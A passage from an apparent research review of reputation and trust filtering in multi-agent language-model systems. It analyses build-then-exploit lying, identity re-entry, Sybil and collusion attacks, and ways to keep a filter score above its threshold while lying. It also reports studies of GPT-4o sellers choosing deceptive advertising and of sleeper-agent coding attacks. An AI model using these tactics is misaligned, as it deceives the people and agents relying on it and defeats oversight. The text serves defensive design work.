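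Opportunists are harder to detect when honest agents also make mistakes. Suppose honest agents are wrong in 10% of their messages, while an opportunist adds some lies to its mistakes and is wrong in 20%. The receiver begins with a 10% suspicion that the research agent is an opportunist. If honest agents never erred, one wrong message would raise that suspicion to 100%. Here it only doubles the odds, which raises the suspicion to 18%, and each correct message lowers it slightly. If the agent is an opportunist, the receiver needs roughly a hundred checked messages to become 90% suspicious. About twenty of those messages will be wrong, ten more than an honest agent would have sent. A plain Beta filter with a threshold of 0.7 would probably never block this agent, because its score would settle near 0.8.

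This model fits language-model agents better than Sobel's does. It suggests that the more often honest agents err, the more lies a sender can pass off as errors. Benabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need restrictions on trading by insiders when truthfulness is hard to verify. Such restrictions would reduce the gain from lying, which reputation alone may not offset.

### Why reputations fade when receivers see only noisy results

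In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove that under fairly general conditions an opportunist can't keep its reputation forever, even if nobody ever fully finds it out. One of their examples can be read as a game between a sender, who can be careful or careless, and a receiver, who can rely on the message or not. The table gives the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

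| | Receiver relies on the message | Receiver doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender is careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Sender is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The sender earns 1 more by being careless, whatever the receiver does. So in a single round, a sender that maximizes its payoff is careless, the receiver doesn't rely on it, and each gets 1. Both would get more if the sender were careful and the receiver relied on it.

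The model now adds some chance that the sender is a committed type, which is careful in every round regardless of payoff. Otherwise the sender is a normal type, which maximizes its payoff over time. Receivers see only a signal of the sender's care, such as whether the message turned out right, which is more likely to be good when the sender was careful. A patient normal sender can then do well for a long time by behaving much like the committed type, with an average payoff close to 2 per round.

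According to the theorem, this doesn't last. If the sender is normal, receivers almost surely become certain of it in the long run, in every Nash equilibrium (every combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own). The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose receivers remain unsure of the sender's type forever.
2. The signals from the two types must then look alike in the long run, since any lasting difference would settle the matter.
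3. Receivers must therefore expect the normal sender to be as careful as the committed one, so they rely on it.
4. But a normal sender that knows receivers will go on relying on it does better by being careless, which contradicts step 3.

Cripps and colleagues also describe how each new signal changes receivers' beliefs less as those beliefs settle, so one lapse eventually does almost no damage to the sender's reputation. A normal sender therefore lapses repeatedly, and receivers eventually learn its type from these lapses.

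The theorem depends on noisy observation. If receivers could see the sender's actions perfectly, one careless message would expose a normal sender, so it could stay careful forever to avoid exposure. The model also assumes that the sender's type never changes, every round has the same payoffs, any signal can follow any action, and receivers could eventually work out the sender's behaviour from the frequency of the signals. Receivers are also assumed to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and to know each type's strategy.

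Like the beliefs in this model, the plain Beta score falls less after a lie when the sender has a longer record of good messages. One lie lowers the research agent's score by 0.023 after forty good messages and by only about 0.0025 after 400, so a sender with a long record can tell more lies before its score falls far. But receivers in the model keep learning until they identify the sender, whereas a filter with a fixed threshold may never act on what the record contains. The filter can therefore do worse than the theorem suggests. A sender that is right 80% of the time keeps its access indefinitely, even if every mistake is deliberate.

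The theorem also assumes constant payoffs, which is a poor fit for agent systems. It covers a sender that gradually becomes careless under unchanging conditions, while the most damaging attack on an agent system may be a single lie on an unusual day. It sets no limit on how long receivers take to learn the sender's type, and they could easily learn it only after losing the money.

The assumption that types never change may be the least realistic for software, because operators replace the models behind their agents and outsiders take agents over. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of long-run reputation should continually renew uncertainty about the sender, for example by letting its type change at random, and they cite earlier models in which reputations then matter in the long run. A receiver that expects such changes has reason to take one bad result seriously even after 400 good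 ones. The plain Beta score can't account for these changes, because it weights marks from before and after an update equally.

Cripps and colleagues note in passing that the opportunist in Benabou and Laroque's model also reveals itself eventually. It may still never be fully found out, because the receivers' suspicion can approach certainty without ever reaching it.

### Do language models exploit reputation rules?

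The reversal test in *Epistemic Context Learning* measured what happens to a receiver when a peer with a good record turns bad, but the researchers decided when the peer would turn. Zhang and colleagues describe a build-then-exploit attack, in which a sender gains trust and then abuses it. As a precedent, they cite a 2026 study by Park and colleagues in which agents build trust with their peers and later inject fabricated information. They add that the studies they draw on don't explicitly target agent reputation.

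*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulates 28 kinds of financial fraud on a social platform, with 2,800 posts. Its malicious agents attract attention in public, gain their targets' trust in private messages, and then deceive them for money. They gain this trust through conversation, so the simulation is better evidence about persuasion than about reputation scores.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would exploit a reputation system without being told to. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. Each seller chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Prices were fixed, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. They then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which appeared in the seller's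 public rating.

| Made and advertised as | Cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised honestly | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

In every round, the researchers also interviewed each seller about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. Each question offered one option that exploited the weakness and one that didn't, and the researchers counted choosing the first as "intent". The sellers kept no memory of the interviews. The table gives the average share of answers that counted as intent.

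| Weakness | The exploiting option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the market | Sell low quality in an imagined final round, after which the market deletes all reputations | 100.0% |
| Re-entry | Escape many bad reviews by returning under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Start of the market | Sell low quality while buyers can't see any history | 43.4% |
| Uneven stakes | Cut prices to build a high reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later" | 23.2% |
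| Delayed ratings | Act dishonestly until the ratings appear | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues take the first result to mean that every seller plans to exploit the end of the market. That seems too strong, since the question was about what a seller would do in a hypothetical final round. In the re-entry question, every seller read that it had many bad reviews for fraud, whether or not this was true. The wording of the options may also have affected the answers, because only the least popular option included the word "dishonestly".

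The question about uneven stakes comes closest to a build-then-exploit attack, but it measures that attack poorly. Lei and colleagues define the weakness as building a reputation in low-stake trades and exploiting it in high-stake ones. Their question, however, was about cutting prices. Honest businesses also cut prices to win customers, and these sellers couldn't cut theirs. The 23.2% therefore doesn't measure how many agents would earn trust in order to betray it.

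The sellers' prompt came close to suggesting that they cheat, though nobody instructed them to. It made profit their only objective, allowed them to advertise any quality regardless of what they produced, and included a calculation of the profit from selling low quality as high.

The sellers' behavior in the market is better evidence than their choices in the interviews. Of the units they listed, 26.2% were low-quality goods advertised as high quality, and there were 10.6 re-entries per run on average. But the rate of false advertising varied widely between versions of the market. It was about 13% in another set of runs with ratings alone. It was only about 2% in runs where the researchers tried to create pressure to cheat by posting messages about rising fees, price wars or debts in the sellers' shared channel. Each version was run only five times, with a single model from 2024, so the results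 can't establish a general rate.

The market was also a weak test of whether a bad reputation deters cheating. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, so ratings affected neither sales nor prices. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could make nine low-quality units and earn $54 by advertising them as high quality, or make four high-quality units and earn $16 honestly. A seller that understood this would have cheated in every round. The sellers mostly advertised honestly, but it isn't clear why. They may have been reluctant to deceive, or may have believed the statement in their prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

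A harsher rule would have made cheating rarer but still profitable. Suppose one round of false advertising had permanently barred a seller from the market, even under a new identity. The most profitable plan would then have been to sell high-quality goods honestly for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, earning $198 instead of the $160 from ten honest rounds. Until the last round, that seller's ratings would have been as good as those of a seller who never meant to cheat.

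Both language models and people show signs of this end-of-market pattern. When the sellers in the simulation advertised low-quality goods as high quality, they focused more on deception in their written reasoning in rounds 8 to 10 than in earlier rounds. Lei and colleagues cite research finding that negative feedback about human sellers on eBay rose by 44% before those sellers left the site.

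## New identities, collusion and borrowed trust

The filter in the running example blocks a sender once its score falls below 0.7, but the block applies only to the sender's name. If new names are free, the operator of a blocked agent can return under another one. This is re-entry, which the older literature calls "whitewashing". An operator can plan on it from the start. Under the new name, the agent sends two good messages, which raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75, and then one false message, which the filter accepts. The operator then drops the name and registers another.

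One in three of the operator's messages is then a successful lie. The filter blocks the two good messages because their sender is still new, so every message the receiver gets from this operator is false.

Heavier penalties don't stop an operator that keeps re-entering under new identities. Suppose the system counts each false message as ten bad marks instead of one. A sender that keeps its name can then lie in only about 4% of its messages and stay above 0.7, down from 30%. The re-entering operator still lies successfully in one message out of three, because it abandons each identity before the penalty matters. The penalty also gives other senders a reason to re-enter. After two good messages and one false one, a sender would need 23 more good messages to get back above 0.7, while a new identity needs only two.

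Re-entry also weakens the threat of exclusion. In the earlier example, a sender caught lying would lose all later earnings, so no lie worth less than 20 fees was profitable. If the sender can start again after two unpaid messages, exposure costs it only about three fees, and a lie worth 2.9 fees is profitable.

### Making newcomers pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, work out how well a community can do when anyone can change names for free. In their model, random pairs of players meet in each period. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, some players leave and others replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

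When players can't change their names, they can cooperate almost all the time by punishing only those who have just misbehaved. For settings where players can freely take new names, Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Anyone who cheats and returns under a new name faces this treatment again, which removes the gain from cheating. If a tenth of the players leave after each period, established players have to defect against newcomers in about 58% of periods.

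These dues apply even to honest newcomers. If a share α of players leaves each period, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α). That is 0.95 when a tenth leave and 0.89 when a fifth leave.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which newcomers transfer value to established players. Newcomers must expect a lower payoff than established players, or anyone could cheat and start again under a new identity. A transfer is the least wasteful way to create this difference, since other methods destroy value. Punishing newcomers only after somebody has cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

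The two blocked messages in the running example are wasteful dues, because the newcomer does the work and nobody uses it. A receiver that checked the work and used it without paying would at least benefit from the trial. Longer trials deter more lies. If newcomers needed eight good messages, the re-entering operator could lie in only one message in nine, and a lie would have to be worth about 7.4 fees to be worthwhile. But every honest newcomer would also have to send eight messages without being paid.

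Later research suggests the best way to treat newcomers depends on the community. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) cites a result by Feldman and colleagues that systems should punish newcomers only when turnover is high. In the model of *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011), a higher starting reputation benefits the community but also increases the incentive to re-enter.

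An entry fee could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary certifies only one name per person in each community, so members can trust newcomers at once. It signs each name cryptographically without seeing it, so it doesn't know who is behind which name. For software agents, the one-name limit would have to apply to operators, because one operator can start any number of agents.

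*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes that, instead of paying a fee, a newcomer should normally need an existing member or an institution to vouch for them. A member who vouches stakes some of their own reputation and loses it if the system catches the newcomer colluding or running false identities. Members can vouch for only a few people a year. New identities also go through a probation designed to make them worth less than a damaged identity, so that members with damaged reputations have no reason to rejoin under a new one.

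### Many identities at once

An operator can also run many identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. This defeats systems that ask several agents the same question in case one is faulty or hostile. If five agents confirm that a supplier's revenue fell, one operator may be running all five.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have roughly equal resources. For example, if a system requires each identity to solve a computing puzzle, an operator with a hundred times the usual computing power can run about a hundred identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes tests like this as discouraging attacks but not preventing them. They don't help much if an attacker needs only a few identities.

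Reputation scores that give unknown identities little weight don't necessarily solve the problem. According to Xia and Wang, Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. In the definition Traupman gives, a function is symmetric if renaming the participants doesn't change the scores. The scores depend only on who rated whom and how, and no participant has a special role.

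An attacker can exploit this by copying the whole community. It registers a double for every other agent, and the doubles rate each other and exchange ratings with the attacker exactly as the originals do. The pattern of ratings then doesn't distinguish the most trusted agent from its double, so a symmetric function must give both the same score.

The theorem doesn't cover functions that start from particular trusted participants. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) notes that Cheng and Friedman found some of these to be Sybil-proof. But a trusted starting point isn't enough by itself. EigenTrust starts from pre-trusted participants, and false identities can still raise a score. In the earlier example with A pre-trusted, X would hold about 4% of all trust if it passed its trust back to A. If X instead invents Y, and the two trust only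 each other, X's own score rises to about 10% and the pair hold 19%.

A maximum-flow function avoids this by treating each rating as a pipe of limited width and scoring an agent by how much trust could flow to it from the receiver. If the only pipe from honest agents to X has a width of 0.1, neither X nor any identity behind it can score more than 0.1. X could still create a hundred identities that score 0.1 each, so a system that adds up scores in a vote would need another limit.

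### False praise and false accusations

Second-hand reports give colluding agents another way to change scores. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, a report from a complete newcomer has no weight, but an accomplice with only two good messages of its own can raise a brand-new identity's score from 0.5 to 0.71 by reporting ten good messages from it. The filter will then accept the new identity's first message, even if it is false. If nobody checks reports, the accomplice keeps its own score and can vouch for the next identity.

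False accusations work in the same way. An honest sender with eight good messages has a score of 0.9. If three agents, each with only two good messages, report ten bad messages apiece from that sender, its score falls to 0.63 and the filter blocks it. A single accuser with forty good messages, making the same report, would lower the score to 0.51. A sender could use accusations to remove a competitor, or the one agent able to contradict it.

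To encourage honest reporting, *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that honest reporters gain reputation, credits and access to more work, while agents caught reporting falsely lose reputation, a deposit and future work. The size of the deposit depends on how often the system catches false reports. If a false accusation is worth 10 to its author and the system catches one in ten, the author must stand to lose at least 100.

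Catching false reports is the hard part. If the truth comes out later, the system can check reports against it. Otherwise it can mostly just compare reports with one another, and colluders who agree on a story will look consistent. Hu and colleagues tested how well their system detects six kinds of attack and how quickly it processes records. Its detection scores were 15% and 16.6% higher, in relative terms, than those of two other detectors, but the tests don't show whether the rewards make agents more honest.

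### Ratings in a deployed registry

In the ERC-8004 registries, almost anyone can rate an agent at almost no cost. Xiong and colleagues examined who left the feedback and whether it was connected to real dealings. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if their blockchain accounts got their first funds from the same source, directly or through intermediate accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
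|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote an average of 387 records each. Reviewers might have paid for services without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base sent any payment of the relevant type to anyone during the study, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

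A shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers are one person. A platform that sets up accounts for its customers could link strangers, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. But the largest linked groups also behaved like automated systems, rating many agents in turn with the same few scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

The registry's summary function makes manipulation easier because it returns a plain average and allows enormous values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 wouldn't solve the problem, because the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments that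 the researchers could trace to it.

These figures describe a young registry with little real activity. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that declared a service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little use. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

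The standard's designers expected some of this. The summary function requires callers to list the reviewers whose ratings they want to include, so each receiver can start from reviewers it trusts. But a receiver needs a way to choose those reviewers, and the systems that were supposed to rate them don't exist yet. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every rating to a verified payment or task, and limiting the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source. Proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because an operator can pay its own agent from a second account and keep the money.

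### Shared errors without collusion

Agents can mislead a vote even if every operator is honest and every score is accurate. Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If three of them form a clone group and always make the same errors, those three decide every vote, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

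When the three clones choose one answer and the other two agents choose the other, there are really two independent opinions against one. The minority's answer is four times as likely to be right as the clones' answer, but the clones win the vote. Weighting votes by reputation doesn't help, because all five agents deserve the same score. A reputation score measures how often an agent is wrong, but doesn't show which other agents are wrong at the same time.

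Real clones don't share every error, so the loss will usually be smaller. But the problem gets worse if the system also scores agents by agreement with the majority, because the clones then raise one another's scores whenever they make the same mistake. MiniRep limits the combined weight of each clone group, but to do this it has to know which agents run on the same model. Checks on operators won't reveal this, since unrelated companies often use the same model.

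### Trust carried from one skill to another

A filter with separate scores for each skill can borrow evidence from one skill to estimate another. Xia and Wang show how a sender can exploit this. Suppose a new agent has reported one share price correctly and has never reported a revenue figure. Its borrowed evidence is one success with a weight of 0.1, and the formula divides this by the total evidence, also 0.1, to give a revenue score of 1.0. The weight and the number of share prices both cancel out, so one easy success produces the same revenue score as a thousand.

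Xia and Wang tested this attack on their data from 14 app-using agents. They added an invented agent with a perfect record on a note-taking app and no record or ability on phone tasks. Agents' results on the two skills had a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing trust from one skill for the other seemed reasonable. The system then chose the invented agent for phone tasks. The system's shortfall from the best available choice rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

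The invented agent also distorted the test designers use to judge whether separate scores are worthwhile. The estimated benefit fell from +0.19 to −0.06, so a designer who trusted the result would have given up separate scores.

Requiring a longer record on the easy skill made no difference, because of the cancellation. Limiting the borrowed evidence also failed. So did setting the weights from the correlations in the data, because the attack exploits a real correlation. The only defence that worked was forbidding borrowing for any agent that had never attempted the target skill, which reduced the shortfall to zero. An attacker could get round this rule by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needed 64 successes on the note-taking app to be chosen, and after two failures 64 weren't enough.

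Adding the Beta score's two starting messages would also remove the cancellation, but Xia and Wang didn't test this. With a weight of 0.1, one correct share price would then give a revenue score of only 0.52, and the agent would need 14 correct prices to pass the threshold of 0.7.

Their attacker is bad at the target skill, so it is easier to stop than a strategic sender. The research agent may be able to report revenue correctly. It could report one small company's revenue truthfully to satisfy the rule, then use its record on share prices to get a false figure for a large contract accepted. Each entry in its record would be genuine, so verifying the entries wouldn't expose the plan.

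### Trust passed along a chain of agents

A filter normally checks the agent that delivers a message, even if the information came from another agent. Suppose an attacker controls a search agent with a reputation score of 0.6. A payment agent would block messages from the search agent, but it accepts messages from an analysis agent with a score of 0.95. If the analysis agent repeats a false revenue figure from the search agent, the figure reaches the payment agent with the analysis agent's score of 0.95.

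*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a similar failure that involves no attacker. One agent takes the wrong user ID from a conversation, and the next agent assumes the ID is valid and looks up the wrong person's accounts. The example comes from a list of threats the researchers compiled with the help of generative AI, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

If the analysis agent doesn't check its sources, its conclusion can hardly be more reliable than they are. If the search agent is right 60% of the time and the analysis agent handles correct information properly 95% of the time, the conclusion will be right about 57% of the time. A filter could calculate this if each message listed the agents that contributed to it, and it would then block the figure because 0.57 is below the threshold. Without such a list, the system will also lower the analysis agent's reputation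 instead of the search agent's when the error is discovered, and the search agent can go on to mislead another honest agent.

Reputation-based filtering depends on correctly identifying who sent each message. In many systems, agents read one shared transcript in which a sender's name is just text. If the search agent can add a line that appears to come from the research agent, the filter applies the research agent's 0.95 score to that line, and the research agent's score drops if the line is judged bad.

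A digital signature prevents this kind of impersonation. In Hu and colleagues' system, a certificate authority confirms each agent's identity, and the agent signs its records with a private key that only it should hold. Software can check the signature before the system uses the record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a signature shows where a record came from but can't guarantee it is true.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the same party still controls the agent. An outsider who takes over the research agent can sign false figures with its key. In ERC-8004, each agent's identity is a token, so its owner can openly transfer control to someone else. The feedback stays attached to the identity, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it.

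## Limiting what a trusted sender can do

After forty good messages, the plain Beta score lets the research agent send 17 false ones in a row before the filter blocks it. A designer can reduce that number by making bad marks lower the score more, by inspecting every message whatever the sender's record, or by limiting how much influence a sender can earn. Each remedy has a drawback, which often falls on honest senders who make ordinary mistakes.

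### Penalty and forgetting factors

A penalty factor makes each bad message count as several. With a factor of 10, the research agent's score after s lies is 41/(42 + 10s), which is 0.788 after one lie and 0.661 after two. The filter therefore accepts two false messages instead of 17.

The penalty applies equally to honest mistakes. The score of a sender that is right with probability p settles near p/(p + 10(1 − p)). An honest sender that is right 95% of the time ends up with a score of about 0.66, so the filter eventually blocks it.

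A forgetting factor instead gives old successes less weight. With Jøsang and Ismail's version and a factor of 0.9, forty good messages leave the research agent with 9.85 messages' worth of good evidence, and each lie reduces that amount further.

| | Good evidence | Bad evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After forty good messages | 9.85 | 0 | 0.916 |
| After one lie | 8.87 | 1 | 0.831 |
| After two lies | 7.98 | 1.9 | 0.756 |
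| After three lies | 7.18 | 2.71 | 0.688 |

The filter accepts three lies and then blocks the sender. But if the system checks blocked messages, a single true one raises the score to 0.711 and restores access, so a sender can keep lying by mixing in true messages. If it repeats four true messages and one false one, its score never falls below 0.71, and a fifth of its messages can be lies indefinitely. If it repeats three true messages and one false one, the filter still accepts every lie but blocks two of the three true messages, so half of the messages that reach the receiver are false.

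A designer can combine the two factors. One lie then lowers the score to 0.473, and the sender needs ten good messages to get back above 0.7. This makes alternation much less attractive, but the filter would also block an honest sender that is right 95% of the time for ten messages after each mistake, which amounts to about 40% of its messages.

| Rule | Lies accepted in a row after 40 good messages | After 400 good messages | Long-run accuracy needed to score 0.7 |
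|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta score | 17 | 171 | 70% |
| Penalty factor of 10 | 2 | 18 | 96% |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 74% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 96% |

The penalty factor alone offers little protection against a sender with a very long record, because 400 successes still outweigh many penalties. Forgetting fixes this by limiting how much evidence the record can hold, though none of these rules prevents a sender's first lie.

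### Reacting to a change in behaviour

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, deal with senders that oscillate between good and bad behaviour in peer-to-peer networks. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "PID-style", after the controllers that keep machines such as ovens at a set temperature. Such a controller responds to the current reading, the accumulated past and the direction of change. A simplified version of the score is

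score = aR + bH + cD

where R is the share of good messages in the latest period, H is the average over earlier periods, and D is R − H. The weight c is larger when behaviour gets worse than when it improves, so trust falls faster than it rises.

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.7, and c is 0.5 for a decline and 0.1 for an improvement. The research agent sends forty good messages in four periods of ten, then lies in half of the next ten. Its score drops to 0.15 + 0.7 − 0.25, or 0.60. Without the last term, the score would have been 0.85, and the filter would have kept accepting the agent's messages.

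This faster reaction hurts an honest sender that has an unlucky spell. If a sender that is usually right 90% of the time makes four mistakes in one period, its score falls to 0.66 instead of 0.81. The last term has almost no effect on a sender that mixes in lies at a constant rate, because R stays close to H. If such a sender lies in two messages out of ten in every period, its score stays at about 0.8.

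### An attacker that prepares for the test

Abedini and colleagues also tested their trust labels against an attacker that deliberately builds a good record. It knew which questions were in the warm-up, answered those correctly, and then argued for a wrong answer to every real question. The table shows how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | No labels | Warm-up, then frozen | Warm-up and spot checks |
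|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

With frozen labels, the attacker kept a perfect trust weight of 1 throughout and did far more damage than it would have without labels. GPT-OSS 120B went from the safest of the five models to the most vulnerable, perhaps because it was more likely to obey the instruction to follow the most trusted peers.

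Continuing to check a random 20% of the real questions helped a great deal. Abedini and colleagues conclude that trust dynamics "hold under adaptive attack", but on three of the five models the attacker still did better than it would have without labels. Slow updating is a likely cause. At the paper's settings, the first failed check lowers a trust weight of 1 only to 0.92, and the weight doesn't fall below 0.5 until the fourth, which takes about twenty questions at an average of one check every five.

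The attacker in this test lied on every question after the practice ended. If it had lied on only one question, the system would have had a one in five chance of checking that question, and would have lowered the trust weight only after the agents had used the answer.

### Inspecting each message as well as the record

A filter can catch a first lie only by examining the message. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, combine such an examination with a record of each sender. They designed their system for sleeper agents, which behave normally until a particular trigger appears and then send harmful instructions or code. It handles each instruction that one agent sends to another as follows:

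1. A small language model, the "fast auditor", reads the instruction. If the instruction is clearly harmless, the system delivers it.
2. If it is doubtful or harmful, the system assembles a jury of agents with relevant roles and enough trust. Each juror reports a risk and its own confidence, both between 0 and 1. A risk above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
3. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its confidence, and decides whether to deliver the instruction.
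4. It updates the sender's trust, which is α/(α + β). A safe instruction adds ω to α, and an unsafe one adds ωΨ to β. The factor ω is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty factor.
5. If the sender's trust falls below 0.3, the system cuts all its links and starts a replica with the same role and an empty memory.

Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 and confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying trust by confidence gives their votes weights of 0.81, 0.45 and 0.30, so the first juror has 52% of the total and can outvote the other two. Since jurors state their own confidence, a compromised juror could give its vote more weight by claiming to be certain. According to the paper, a coordinated group could also get past the jury if it dominated a subject area.

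The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. With a Ψ of 10, a sender with forty good messages would stay in the group until its tenth detected violation. In the paper's case study, which mixed 20 attacks into 100 turns, the system did not isolate the attacker until turn 69. Until then, the group's safety depended on the auditor and the jury catching each attack.

The replica can help if the attack came through the old agent's memory, but if the trigger is part of the underlying model, a replica running on that model will have it too. The replica's trust also rises almost immediately, to about 0.95 in the case study, so the system in effect readmits the agent without penalty.

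### How much of DynaTrust's protection comes from trust?

The researchers tested DynaTrust on teams of programming agents, with five ordinary programming tasks for every adversarial trigger. Some of the coding agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then sent harmful instructions or code that another model had generated from a standard set of harmful requests. The tests covered four agent frameworks and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows averages across these frameworks and models, excluding attacks that the underlying model refused without help.

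| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that examines messages without keeping a record, blocked 48.7% of attacks. DynaTrust, which tolerates occasional failures, blocked slightly fewer attacks than immediate isolation but let the team complete many more ordinary tasks.

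To find out which parts mattered, the researchers also tested DynaTrust with some of them removed. These are averages over the 20 combinations of framework and model:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except trust updates | 80% | 7% |
| Full system | 92% | 2% |

Most of the protection therefore came without updating trust. Trust updates added 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by about two thirds, which is useful, but less so than the paper's emphasis on evolving trust suggests.

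The source of the first 80 points is less clear. In the published design, the auditor only decides which instructions reach the jury, so adding it to the jury shouldn't double the number of attacks blocked. Isolation and replacement may account for the difference, since an attack by an already isolated agent can count as blocked.

The attacks were also relatively easy to recognise by their content, since a request for malicious code looks suspicious to a safety-trained model. A false revenue figure looks like any other, so the auditor would probably deliver the message without calling a jury, and the system would record it as a success for the sender.

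### Adjusting a trusted sender's weight before the vote

MiniRep uses its check of the current messages to adjust how much each answer counts. Its quality score q combines the estimate of a verifier model with 1.5 billion parameters and the agreement among answers, counting each clone group as one source. A second, much smaller network looks for signs of an attack, such as an instruction to override the task or a false claim that other agents agree. The sender's weight is then

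weight = historical weight × e^(3(q − median quality) − 8 × risk) × penalties

A sender keeps 41% of its historical weight if its answer has zero risk and a quality 0.3 below the median. If the detector flags an answer of median quality, the risk is at least 0.9 and a penalty of 0.01 also applies, so the sender keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its historical weight. A good record therefore gives a sender almost no protection when the detector catches a lie, though a lie that the detector misses keeps much of the influence that the record earned.

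MiniRep also restricts a flagged sender for at least three tasks. It keeps a record of the sender's suspicious behaviour, which fades faster after several consecutive answers of reasonable quality. The measure of recent quality falls faster than it rises. If it stands at 0.9, one answer of quality 0.1 lowers it to 0.66, and the sender then needs 19 answers of quality 0.9 to bring it back to 0.85.

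To limit shared errors, MiniRep caps the total weight of each clone group at

p(1 + 0.15(√m − 1))

where m is the number of agents in the group and p is the largest weight among them. Three equally weighted clones together count for 1.11 agents. In the earlier example of five equally reliable agents, the two independent agents would now outvote the three clones. The cap has a cost when the cloned model is much better than the others, because the group then loses weight that it deserves.

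### MiniRep's results by dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each dataset. They combined seven kinds of attack with four ways of choosing the agents and four ways of choosing the attackers, which gave 112 attacked conditions per dataset. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven simpler methods, which include a plain majority vote and the Beta score.

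| Dataset and measure | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels, all correct | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Emotion labels, with partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |
| Competition mathematics | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Python programming | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |

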